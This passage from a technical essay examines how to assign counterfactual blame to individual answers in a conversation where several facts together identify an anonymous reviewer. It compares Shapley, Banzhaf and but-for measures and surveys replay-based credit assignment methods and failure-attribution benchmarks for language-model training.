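| District | 1 | 1 | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| Birth year | 1 | 1 | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| Occupation | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Employer | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An answer about the reviewer's favourite restaurant would score 0 on all four measures. Asking the questions in a different order doesn't change any of the scores.

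If the model gives or withholds each answer at random with equal probability, an answer's Banzhaf index is how much giving it raises the chance of identification compared with withholding it. Training on a single score for each whole conversation therefore divides blame in the same proportions as the Banzhaf index, when averaged over enough conversations. The proportions shift somewhat if the model answers more or less than half the time.

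### Late answers and unknown askers

The scores in the table don't depend on when the identification happened. Chockler and Halpern show how much timing can matter with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. If the causal model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has none.

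By the same reasoning, a trainer could record when the asker could first name the reviewer. The employer came after that, so it would get 0 and the occupation would keep its 1/2. But the order of the questions would then affect the blame again. The simpler model seems better for training, since an AI that gives both facts reveals the name whichever comes first.

Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility each should have expected to bear.

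A model that answers strangers is in a similar position. Suppose 1,000 people ask only for the reviewer's occupation, and one of them has read the district and birth year in a newspaper. The answer to that person has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If the model can't tell the askers apart, each answer has a degree of blame of 0.001. This figure is sensible for deciding whether to answer, but it doesn't help divide blame among several answers to one person.

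### More blame than harm, and harm without blame

With three necessary facts, the but-for scores for a single identification add up to 3, and with a hundred they would add up to 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that such a total isn't an arithmetic mistake, though it looks like one.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform, and if any of the four stays away, all the miners die. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people alone. Leaving would save those fifty but let the hundred miners die. Dividing credit equally would still favor leaving, because each rescuer's share is only twenty-five lives. Parfit concludes that each of the four saves all hundred, with the others' help.

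The Shapley value credits each rescuer with twenty-five lives, so it would lead to the wrong choice here. It can also lead to the wrong choice in the reviewer's case. Suppose exposing the reviewer does harm H, and withholding the district would do half as much harm to honest users. If the model is going to give the other two facts anyway, withholding the district is better, because it prevents all of H. But the Shapley penalty for giving the district would be only H/3, which is less than the H/2 harm of withholding it, so the penalty would be too small to make the model withhold it.

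Training doesn't hold the other answers fixed, however. If all three answers get a penalty of H at once, the model may learn to withhold all three when withholding one would prevent the harm. A trainer could avoid this by changing one answer and then recalculating. Once the model reliably withholds the district, the harm is gone and the other two answers score 0.

The opposite failure, assigning too little blame, is harder to defend. Suppose the asker has read the reviewer's district and birth year in the newspaper, and the model then gives both the occupation and the employer. Either answer would have been enough to identify the reviewer, so both get a but-for score of 0, and neither is blamed even though the model exposed the reviewer. The other three measures give each answer 1/2.

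The legal scholars Hart and Honoré thought the test of necessity "must break down altogether" in such cases unless a test of sufficiency supplements it (quoted in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft by Parfit, 1988). The legal scholar Richard Wright combined the two in the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the approach based on causal models.

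In the reviewer's case, an answer passes the NESS test if it belongs to a minimal unsafe set. All four facts pass and the restaurant fails, which is the right result. But the test doesn't determine the size of each penalty, so a trainer would still have to decide that.

The measures that do provide amounts can assign less combined blame to substitutes as their number grows. The occupation alone has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding the employer reduces the combined share of the two to 1/6, and a third equivalent fact would reduce the combined share of all three to 1/10. The rest of the blame moves to the district and the birth year. This is reasonable as advice about what to withhold, since withholding one fact is easier than withholding three. But it also lets a model reduce the blame for a revealing answer by giving the same information again in another form.

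### Requirements that conflict

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines how to divide blame among agents working towards a shared goal. The blame is for the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the one it got. An agent's but-for score is how much the result would have improved if that agent alone had switched to its best behaviour.

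One can apply this to a conversation by treating each answer as a team member whose best behaviour would have been silence. The scores for the reviewer are the same as before.

Triantafyllou and colleagues list properties that a good method should have and prove which methods have them. The last column of the table shows their own method, average participation.

| Property | But-for | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
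|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the loss | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total blame equals the loss | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| Equal contributions get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent who never makes a difference gets no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame depends only on what an agent adds to each group, and never falls when that rises | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
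| Acting better never increases an agent's blame | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |

They also consider a stricter rule, that no group should get more blame than the loss it could have prevented by itself. None of these four methods satisfies it. A fifth method does, but it can assign no blame at all for a loss. In the newspaper case, neither the occupation nor the employer could have prevented the harm alone, so both would have to get zero blame.

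The Shapley value is the only method with the second, third and fifth properties together. It lacks only the last property, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show why with a small game. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and 0.9 otherwise.

Suppose both agents choose 0. The loss is 2, and either agent could have prevented all of it by choosing 2, so each gets a blame of 1. Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead. The team then earns 0.9 whatever the second agent does, so the loss falls to 1.1 and the second agent can't reduce it further. The first agent therefore gets all 1.1 of the blame, more than it got for choosing 0, even though its new choice reduced the loss.

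Triantafyllou and colleagues use the example to prove that no method, the Shapley value or any other, can have the second, third, fourth and last properties in the table together. In training, this could mean that a model gets a larger penalty for making one answer slightly safer. That can happen only if the change leaves the other answers less able to prevent the harm, and nobody seems to have checked how often this occurs in conversations.

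In a simulation, one agent steered through a grid with dangerous squares, and a second could override it at a penalty. The second agent acted best when it had an accurate picture of how the first behaved. It also got the least blame in that case under the but-for test and average participation, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index it could get less blame when its picture was inaccurate.

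The Banzhaf index can over-blame because its formula doesn't require the total blame to equal the loss. Suppose the reviewer's club had only 100 members, so any two of the three facts would identify the reviewer. The occupation would complete the identification when added to the district alone or the birth year alone, which are two of the four possible sets of the other facts, so its index would be 2/4. The other two facts would each get the same index, and the three answers together would get 3/2 for one identification.

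Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same in a second simulation, where four agents made the wrong choice at every step. When any one agent could have corrected the outcome alone, the but-for scores added up to more than the loss. When at least two had to change, every but-for score was 0, and the Banzhaf scores added up to more than the loss instead.

A trainer could rescale the Banzhaf scores so that they always add up to the loss. The rescaled scores would have the second and third properties, but only the Shapley value has both of those and the fifth, so the rescaled scores must lack the fifth. An answer's blame could then fall even though the answer added at least as much to every group's loss as before.

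Average participation calculates how much loss every possible group of agents could have prevented. It divides each group's amount equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group, then averages over all the groups. For the three facts about the reviewer, each answer gets 1/3, as under the Shapley value. When the employer is added, the district and the birth year get 25% each, and the occupation and the employer get about 18% each.

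Those figures add up to 87%, so the method assigns 13% of the harm to no one. The unassigned share can be much larger. If four answers each revealed the reviewer's name outright, only withholding all four would prevent the harm. That is one of the fifteen possible groups of answers, so the method would assign only 7% of the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that blaming too little can encourage bad behaviour.

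The method also distinguishes less sharply between answers. The occupation's share is more than twice its Shapley value, because the method gives it half the credit for the group of district and occupation, even though withholding the district alone would have prevented the harm. This is a disadvantage for a trainer who wants to know which fact to withhold.

Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. They also think no agent should get more blame merely because the person assigning it doesn't know exactly how the agents behave. They name this requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

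### Compared with what?

Removing an answer from a transcript requires putting something in its place, and the choice of replacement can change the answer's share of the blame from almost all to none. Suppose the asker already has the reviewer's district and birth year, and the model reveals that the reviewer is a pilot. The table shows the blame for this answer, measured by how much it raises the asker's chance of picking the right name compared with each possible replacement.

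| What happens instead | Candidates left | Blame for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no answer | 10 | 0.9 |
| The model refuses, as it would have done whatever the occupation | 10 | 0.9 |
| The model refuses only because the occupation would single someone out | 1 | 0 |
| The model says "works in transport", as three of the ten do | 3 | 0.67 |
| The asker finds the occupation in a newspaper | 1 | 0 |

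The third row uses the earlier case of nine teachers and one pilot, where refusing to answer reveals who the pilot is, so the true answer is no worse than a refusal. Silence and refusal are therefore different baselines, even though both withhold the fact.

A vaguer answer is often the fairest comparison, because the model could reasonably have written it. This comparison also gives the model credit for being useful. If honest users get most of what they need from "works in transport", the trainer can blame the model for the extra precision without discouraging it from answering at all. Triantafyllou and colleagues go further and compare each agent with the best it could have done.

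Another possible baseline is what the model does on average, as in the advantage used in reinforcement learning. If the model always gives the occupation, that average already includes the harm, and the answer's advantage is 0. A trainer who wants to change such a habit has to make the model occasionally try something else.

People's judgements about causes also depend partly on what they consider normal, and Halpern considers a refined definition of causation that takes this into account. Triantafyllou and colleagues show why normality matters with an example of a collision between two drivers. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other kept to the speed limit but probably would have avoided the crash by speeding. Comparing outcomes therefore puts more blame on the second driver, who obeyed the law.

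Similarly, each of the three answers about the reviewer was a normal reply to an ordinary question, and a refusal would have been strange. If answers should be compared only with normal behaviour, perhaps no single answer is to blame. A high but-for score therefore shows only that changing the answer would have prevented the harm, not that the answer broke a rule.

The trainer must also decide whether to account for how the asker would react to the change. Suppose the model gave the district, birth year and occupation, and was never asked about the employer. If the trainer deletes the occupation and leaves the rest of the transcript alone, ten candidates remain and the occupation scores 1. But a determined asker who was refused the occupation might have asked for the employer next. If the model would have given it, the occupation scores 0. The second comparison is closer to what a refusal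 would achieve, but it requires the trainer to guess what the asker would have done.

### Facts the asker could find elsewhere

Developers sometimes defend an answer by pointing out that the information is public. Parfit gives the clearest argument for this defense. Suppose someone can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and knows that somebody else will save the life. They should save the arm, because the life will be saved either way. Parfit applies the same reasoning to harm. If the asker would have found the reviewer's occupation anyway, the model's answer harmed nobody, and a refusal would only have inconvenienced honest users.

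Brown and colleagues' measure of misuse uplift follows the same reasoning, because it does not count what an attacker could do with a weak model alone.

However, the argument depends on what the asker would have found, not on what was available somewhere. Parfit's rescuer knows that the other person will act, but a trainer seldom knows what an asker would have done without the answer. Suppose 40% of askers who were refused would have found the occupation elsewhere, and the rest would have given up with ten candidates left. Without the answer, the average chance of picking the right name would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. The answer raised that chance to 1, so its blame is 0.54, compared with 0.9 if nobody could have found the occupation elsewhere.

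A more serious objection is that everyone can use the same excuse. If two companies' models would both give the occupation, each company can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. Under the but-for test, neither answer is then to blame, and the same is true of every answer when there are more companies. A newspaper that printed the occupation years ago is different, because nobody can now decide to withhold it.

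The harm an answer does also depends on which facts are already public. Giving someone's occupation adds little if the newspaper has already printed it. But if the newspaper has printed the person's district and birth year instead, the occupation completes the identification, and the answer is more dangerous than it would be if nothing were public. The two courts in *Halkin* disagreed over which of these situations applied to the leaks about Shamrock.

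The reasonable position is therefore to reduce blame if the same fact was publicly available, in proportion to how likely the asker was to find it, and to increase blame if the other facts were public. The two companies still receive no blame under this approach, but Parfit tries to explain, in his best-known argument about such cases, why they might have acted wrongly.

### Wrong because of what the acts do together

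Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a puzzle for consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. If my act makes no difference, consequentialism apparently can't condemn it, even if the results are bad when enough people do the same. The philosopher Julia Nefsky describes one response, which is that perhaps the act does make a difference, or at least might have made one.

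In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed. Neither X nor Y made the victim worse off, because the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposed that an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together do harm.

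This approach needs a rule for who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire played no part in the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

The rule works well when the district and the birth year are already in the newspaper. The smallest group of answers whose withholding would have protected the reviewer is then the occupation and the employer, so both answers are at fault. The rule works less well when the model gave all four facts. Withholding either the district or the birth year alone would have protected the reviewer, so there are two smallest groups of one answer each, and the occupation and the employer belong to neither. Parfit knew that some cases have no unique smallest group and that his rule would need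 an addition.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, raises a more basic objection. Parfit tests whether one act harms someone by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that act, leaving everything else as it was. Petersson applies the same test to the set of both shots. If X and Y had not both fired, the smallest change from what happened would be that only one of them fired, and the victim would still have died. By Parfit's own test, the set doesn't harm the victim either, so belonging to it can't be what makes each shot wrong.

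The objection is strong, because Parfit's result again depends on the baseline. He has to assume that without the set neither shot would have happened, and he gives no reason for preferring that comparison. Petersson suggests that anyone who still wants to condemn both shots should argue that each one started a process that tended towards the victim's death. This argument fits the employer in the newspaper case, which would have been enough by itself, but not the district given to a stranger, which leaves a hundred candidates and doesn't clearly tend towards anything.

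Parfit had changed his mind by the 1988 draft, where he wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. Whether X deserves blame depends on what X intended and had reason to believe. If neither X nor Y knew about the other, both attempted murder. Parfit also warned against assuming a "fixed quantity of blame, to be shared out", since two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of one. If that is right, the requirement that blame add up to the harm has no moral basis, although it may still be useful for training.

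This account of blame doesn't transfer directly to a model's answers, because they have no separate intentions. But Parfit's draft also describes a map that fits training surprisingly well, on which better outcomes are higher ground. X and Y stand in a flat valley, where neither can climb by moving alone, although both could climb by moving together. If acting differently also has a small downside, the valley becomes a low peak, and anyone who moves alone goes down.

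Training improves a model in small steps, each better than the last, so it can get stuck in the same places. For the asker who has read the newspaper, suppose each answer is worth 0.2 to honest users and exposing the reviewer does 1 unit of harm.

| What the model gives | Value to users | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and employer | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Only one of them | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
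| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving neither answer is best, but a model that gives both does worse if it withholds only one. Under the but-for test, each answer has a value of 0.2 and gets no blame, so training encourages both. This changes only if the model already withholds one answer more than 20% of the time, because withholding the other then prevents enough harm to outweigh the lost value.

The Shapley value avoids this problem. It assigns each answer half the harm, which is more than the answer's value of 0.2, so training discourages both. If three facts of the same value were necessary, each would be assigned a third of the harm, and training would at first discourage all three, although withholding one would be enough to prevent the harm.

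## Estimating counterfactual blame and training on it

To use any of these measures, a trainer has to know what would have happened without a particular answer. In the anonymous reviewer case, anyone with the membership list can find this out by counting candidates. Most conversations have no such list, so the trainer has to estimate the result, and the estimate can take a lot of resources, be noisy or be wrong.

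### Running the conversation again

The most direct method is to go back to the point before an answer, change the answer and see how things turn out. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, did this with small teams of language models that solve maths problems. Each model has a role, such as planning or checking, and passes its message on to the next. The team scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Their method, C3, values a message as follows:

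1. Save everything the team wrote before the message.
2. Have the same model write several alternative messages from that point.
3. Continue the run from each alternative to the end, several times, and average the final scores.
4. Subtract the average score of the other alternatives.

Training uses the result as the advantage. In the reviewer example, suppose again that the model answers each question 63% of the time, so a quarter of conversations expose the reviewer, and that exposure scores −1. With enough replays, a trainer would find these values for a conversation where the model answers every question.

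| Answer | Expected score before it | Expected score after it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Favourite restaurant | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Birth year | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.23 |
| Occupation | −0.63 | −1 | −0.37 |

The credits add up to −0.75, which is what a single reward for the whole conversation would have given to each of these answers.

The later facts get more blame here, so the order of the questions matters again, but the difference averages out over many conversations. The birth year gets −0.23 if the model has already given the district, and otherwise it gets 0 because exposure is no longer possible. Each fact averages −0.15 over all the conversations in which the model gives it, the same as under a single reward. Replaying therefore reaches the same division of blame with far fewer undeserved penalties.

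A replay also measures something different from a but-for score. The district's but-for score is 1, because the other two answers stay as they were. In a replay, the model may refuse a later question, so giving the district raises the chance of exposure only from 0 to 0.4.

### How many replays it takes

Each continuation can end differently, so the averages are noisy. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the noise in one credit has a variance of

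σ² × n / (c × (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the final score once the alternative is fixed. Chen and colleagues checked this formula on six kinds of team, with 2 to 10 messages per run, and the observed noise stayed within about 10% of it.

The number of roles doesn't appear in the formula, but credit for early messages was much less reliable in some of the longer chains. The researchers split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives for a run's opening message in the same order. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 for a chain of two roles, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. From two roles to ten, the noise roughly doubled and the real differences between alternatives shrank to a twenty-fifth of their size. In the ten-role chain, the first role only restates the problem, so its wording rarely affects the result. Length alone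 doesn't explain the pattern, because a team of two roles that took two turns each, four turns in all, scored 0.46, while a chain of three roles scored 0.16.

An early answer in a conversation can have the same problem. Suppose training has already made the model cautious, so after it gives the district, it gives each of the other two facts only 10% of the time. Giving the district then leads to exposure in 1% of continuations. A trainer would need about 400 continuations for that 1% to be two standard errors above zero.

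Training a second network, a critic, to predict how each alternative will turn out avoids the need for continuations. In the two-role team, the critic's ranking of alternatives correlated at only 0.29 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations of each. C3 reached 0.69 with four continuations, and two such reference rankings correlated with each other at 0.73. Giving the critic four times as much training data did not close the gap.

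### What a replay has to restore

Zhang proves two results about when such comparisons can be trusted. The first is encouraging. Let a be the answer the model gave and a′ a replacement drawn from some stated source, such as the model's own alternatives or a fixed refusal. The effect of the answer is

effect = average of [score with a − score with a′]

The average difference over replays is an unbiased estimate of this effect if the trainer restores the same state before each answer and then uses the same policy for later answers, the same conversation length and the same scoring method in both branches. Changing any of these conditions, or the source of a′, changes what the trainer is estimating, so the estimate is unbiased only for the protocol used.

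The maths teams meet the condition almost automatically, since each role reads only text that the system has recorded. Redrawing the output of a random component, such as a search tool, adds noise but no bias. Hidden state is a bigger problem, because the guarantee no longer applies if something that affects the outcome is neither recorded nor redrawn. Even feeding a model its own earlier text doesn't perfectly restore its internal state, so Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to see how much they differ.

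In a conversation with a member of the public, the hidden state includes what that person already knows. A trainer can't save that state and restart the person from it, so the alternative is to learn from records of past conversations. Zhang's second result shows that text records may not be enough to determine even whether an answer helped or did harm.

The proof compares two imaginary worlds that produce identical records. In an illustrative story, half the people who ask for the reviewer's occupation have ordinary accounts and get an answer. A filter refuses the other half because the provider distrusts them. The records contain the question, the reply and the result, but not the account type. The reviewer stays anonymous every time, so every result is scored 1.

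| | Ordinary asker, answered (recorded) | Same asker, if refused | Distrusted asker, refused (recorded) | Same asker, if answered | Effect of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1/2 |
| World 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |

In world 1, ordinary askers would have gone to a website that names the reviewer if they had been refused. Answering everybody gives an average score of 1 and refusing everybody gives 1/2, so answering protects the reviewer. In world 2, the distrusted askers already have the district and birth year. Answering everybody gives 1/2 and refusing everybody gives 1, so answering does harm. The recorded columns are the same in both worlds, so collecting more records of this kind would not help tell them apart.

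The example depends on the account type influencing the reply without appearing in the record. Zhang states that records are enough to learn from if, among conversations with the same recorded state, the choice of reply is unrelated to what would have happened under either choice, and both replies sometimes occur. A chatbot whose full input is recorded comes close to meeting these conditions, because given that input, only chance determines which answer it writes. A separate filter, or a stored note about the user that the record leaves out, would violate them. The record must also contain the outcome, but a provider seldom learns whether somebody later exposed a reviewer.

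### Deleting answers and sampling sets

Editing the transcript and scoring it again takes less computation than generating continuations. Zhang describes a method called SPRO that removes one step from a solution and measures how far the probability of reaching the right answer falls. This requires only one extra score per step. It is in effect the but-for test, so it also misses a step's contribution when another step can substitute for it.

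Deletion can also put later participants in a situation they would never meet. If a trainer deletes the reviewer's district from a transcript, the asker's next message may still thank the model for it. Chen and colleagues prove that removing a message that later roles read can add a fixed error to the credit at that point, which more runs don't reduce. All the alternatives at one point share the same error, so their ranking doesn't change. But the error can differ from one point to another, which makes it harder to divide blame among several answers.

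SCAR, another method in Zhang's survey, estimates Shapley values for the segments of a model's reasoning. An exact calculation requires scoring every possible set of segments, and the number of sets doubles with each additional segment, so SCAR samples instead. A common way to sample is to draw random orders, add the contributors one at a time and record what each adds. For the three facts about the reviewer, whichever fact comes last in an order gets all the blame. After 100 random orders, each fact's estimated share would typically be within about 0.05 of the correct 1/3.

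The table shows how the required computation grows. Seven is the median length of the harmful sequences that Pramod and colleagues collected, and thirteen is the maximum. The replays use four alternatives for each answer and four continuations of each alternative.

| Method | Work for 7 answers | Work for 13 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every answer | 364 new answers | 1,300 new answers |
| Delete each answer in turn | 7 scores | 13 scores |
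| Exact Shapley values | 128 scores | 8,192 scores |

The work of replaying grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, because a longer conversation has more answers to replay and more turns after each. Somebody also has to play the asker in every continuation. The scores in the other two rows are easy to compute if a program can check a membership list, but take much more work if a judge has to decide what each set of answers would enable.

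Replaying only the turns that seem important can save money. Zhang reports that CARL, which updates only the actions where the model was least certain, matched full training with 72% fewer updates. This shortcut would probably miss the reviewer's case, because a model that reads an occupation from a file has little uncertainty about what to write.

### Judging in hindsight

Once a conversation is over, one can ask which answers are unusually common among those that ended the same way. The hindsight ratio makes this precise:

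ratio = (probability of the answer given the outcome) / (usual probability of the answer)

In the reviewer example, the model gives the district in 63% of all conversations and in 100% of those that expose the reviewer, so the ratio is 1/0.63, or about 1.59. The birth year and the occupation have the same ratio wherever they come in the conversation, and the restaurant has a ratio of 1. The ratio therefore treats the district, birth year and occupation more evenly than the credits from replaying did. It still treats substitutes unevenly. If the model gives the occupation and then the employer, the occupation's ratio is about 1.16 and the employer's is 1, because the reviewer has already been exposed.

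The difficulty is estimating these probabilities from a limited number of conversations. HCAPO gives a language model the outcome and has it reassess each turn, without actually rerunning the conversation. Zhang points out that such a judgement depends on the model making it, and that giving the model the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from contribution.

*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) combines hindsight with a limited number of reruns to train agents that answer questions with a search tool. After each turn, the system measures how much more or less probable the known correct answer has become. If the probability has fallen a lot, the system goes back to before that turn, tries several new turns and continues one of them to the end. It chooses among these candidates in proportion to their estimated ratios, so one with a ratio of 3 is chosen three times as often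 as one with a ratio of 1. When the final results pass back up the tree, each branch counts in inverse proportion to its ratio, which offsets the preference for high ratios. The correction is exact for an idealised version of the sampling and approximate for the trees the system builds.

Each new branch requires a few trial turns and one full continuation, much less than replaying everything. The method had higher average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks than all the alternatives tested, with three base models. Like the turn credit of Tao and colleagues, it requires a known correct answer during training.

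### Results from training

C3 has the clearest results for training on counterfactual credit for single messages. In a second survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) found that C3 was the only one of 84 works collected up to May 2026 that explicitly estimates such credit. The C3 experiments used a planner and a solver, both based on the small model Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, under two limits on message length.

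| Source of credit | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 88.5% |
| Learned critic | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| One score for the whole run | 74.5% | 89.0%, later 1.9% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% |

With the short limit, C3 led by more than eight points over five training runs. With the longer limit, all three methods finished within a point of one another, except that the one trained on a single score collapsed. The untrained model already scored 88.5% when it had room to write, so C3's large lead may come mostly from learning to finish within 512 tokens. C3 kept more of its lead on a harder test, AMC23, where it scored 81.1% against 78.3% for the critic. The figures for the longer limit come from one trained model per method.

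C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic. In a team of two, eight independent runs require 16 messages, while C3 generates two plans and four solutions to each, for a total of 10 messages. The saving comes from reusing the plans, and it would be hard to maintain in a 13-turn conversation if the trainer wanted to assign credit to every turn.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) removes a whole participant instead of replacing one message. Its method, CCPO, trains a thinker that reasons about a maths problem and a solver that reads the reasoning and answers. The thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the solver gets alone, so a thinker that adds nothing to the score gets zero credit, even when the team is right. The solver's credit can't be calculated the same way, because without the solver there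 would be no answer to score.

The results were mixed. On MATH500, CCPO beat a shared reward with all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, it gained ten points with two of them but lost 12.5 with another. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the 12.5-point loss was five problems. With a different training algorithm, CCPO did worse than a shared reward on MATH500 for one of two models. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

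All three training studies rewarded correct answers to maths or factual questions. None penalised harm, let alone harm that several answers do together, so applying their results to the reviewer's case is an inference. The formulas work equally well with negative scores. It is less clear that the estimates would be good enough, because combined harm may be rarer and harder to recognise than a solver's mistakes, which are common and easy to check.

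### Finding the step that went wrong

Other research tests whether language models can read the record of a failed run and identify the agent and the step responsible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (a different team from the one behind C3), collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled each one. Among judges that couldn't rerun the system, the best in most settings was an agent that could search the record. A second version of this agent could also rerun the system from suspicious points. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on an older benchmark, Who&When.

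| Test | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 runs | Sees only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| 220 runs | Sees the full record | 66% | 30% |
| 220 runs | Sees the full record and can rerun | 67% | 33% |
| Who&When, about 9 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% |
| Who&When, about 9 steps | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, about 29 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra | 68% | 36% |
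| Who&When, about 29 steps | Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |

The judges found the right agent far more often than the right step. Seeing the instructions and inputs each agent received nearly doubled their step accuracy on the 220 runs, while being able to rerun the system added only three points. A trainer who penalised whichever step the judge picked would therefore often penalise the wrong one. The figures for the longer Who&When runs are rough, because they appear to come from a test set of only 28 transcripts.

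*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tried to improve the judge by checking how each agent used the information it received, such as whether it misread a correct result or faithfully passed on someone else's error. On 1,228 failed runs, this raised step accuracy by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points over reading the whole run at once. Most of the reliable improvement came from checking how agents used information, while tracing where it came from gave inconsistent gains. The reviewer's conversation contains no such misuse, because the model reports every fact correctly.

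Some of the low scores may be due to the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. The experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert who thought the agents should have searched the web first blamed a different step from an expert who found it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper argues that benchmarks that accept only one step as correct count reasonable judgements as errors. Several judgements sampled from each model matched the range of expert opinion well.

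Experts seem to agree more when they share a definition. In the study of 220 runs, annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Before any discussion, their agreement on that step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts for MP-Bench, by contrast, got no guidance on what a correct run should look like.

Some of the problem also lies in the models. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of seven small open models. For one of them, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, against 14% for the best of three ways of asking the model. The activations apparently contained information that the model didn't use when answering. But the probes learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap may come from learning the annotators' habits.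 The test requires access to a model's activations, so nobody could run it on the closed models in the table.

A shared definition wouldn't settle the reviewer's case. If failure means exposing the reviewer, it becomes inevitable with the third fact, the occupation, so the answer that gave it is at fault under the first definition. *BLADE* uses another common definition, the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. Withholding the first fact, the district, would have been enough, so that answer is at fault under this definition, if a correct and ordinary answer counts as an error at all. Both definitions are reasonable for finding a mistake in a program, but here they identify answers at opposite ends of a conversation that looks harmless.

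### Answers with nothing to compare

Replaying works only if the alternatives differ. Suppose the asker already has the reviewer's district and birth year, and the model writes four possible replies about the occupation. Three say "pilot" and one says "works in transport", which isn't enough to identify the reviewer. Each reply scores −1 if it identifies the reviewer and 0 otherwise, minus the average score of the other three. The three precise replies each get −1 − (−2/3) = −0.33, and the vague one gets 0 − (−1) = +1. If all four say "pilot", they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

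A trainer can add a refusal or a vaguer reply by hand. The precise reply then gets its full −1 compared with a refusal. Zhang's first result also covers this comparison, as long as the trainer states it.

Substitutes cause a problem here, as they do under the but-for test. If the model always gives both the occupation and the employer to this asker, both answers get zero blame. If it gives the employer only 63% of the time, giving the occupation raises the chance of exposure from 0.63 to 1 and so gets some blame. That blame shrinks as the model becomes more likely to give the employer. Sampled Shapley values avoid this problem.

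### Replaying with a simulated asker

To continue a conversation after changing an answer, a trainer needs someone to write the asker's next message. In practice, another language model would write it, and that model may not react as people do.

Suppose the asker has the district and birth year, and the model refuses to give the occupation but would give the employer if asked. After the refusal, a real asker asks for the employer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among ten candidates. The chance of picking the right name is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so giving the occupation would have made a difference of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the simulated asker thinks of the employer only 10% of the time, the chance after a refusal falls to 0.19 and the blame for giving the occupation rises to 0.81. Running more simulations would make the 0.81 more precise but no closer to 0.36.

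A simulated attacker built to be persistent can cause the opposite error. It will nearly always find another route, so each refusal looks useless and each answer looks blameless. Real conversations could show how often people persist after a refusal, but not what those people already knew or what they found elsewhere after they stopped asking.
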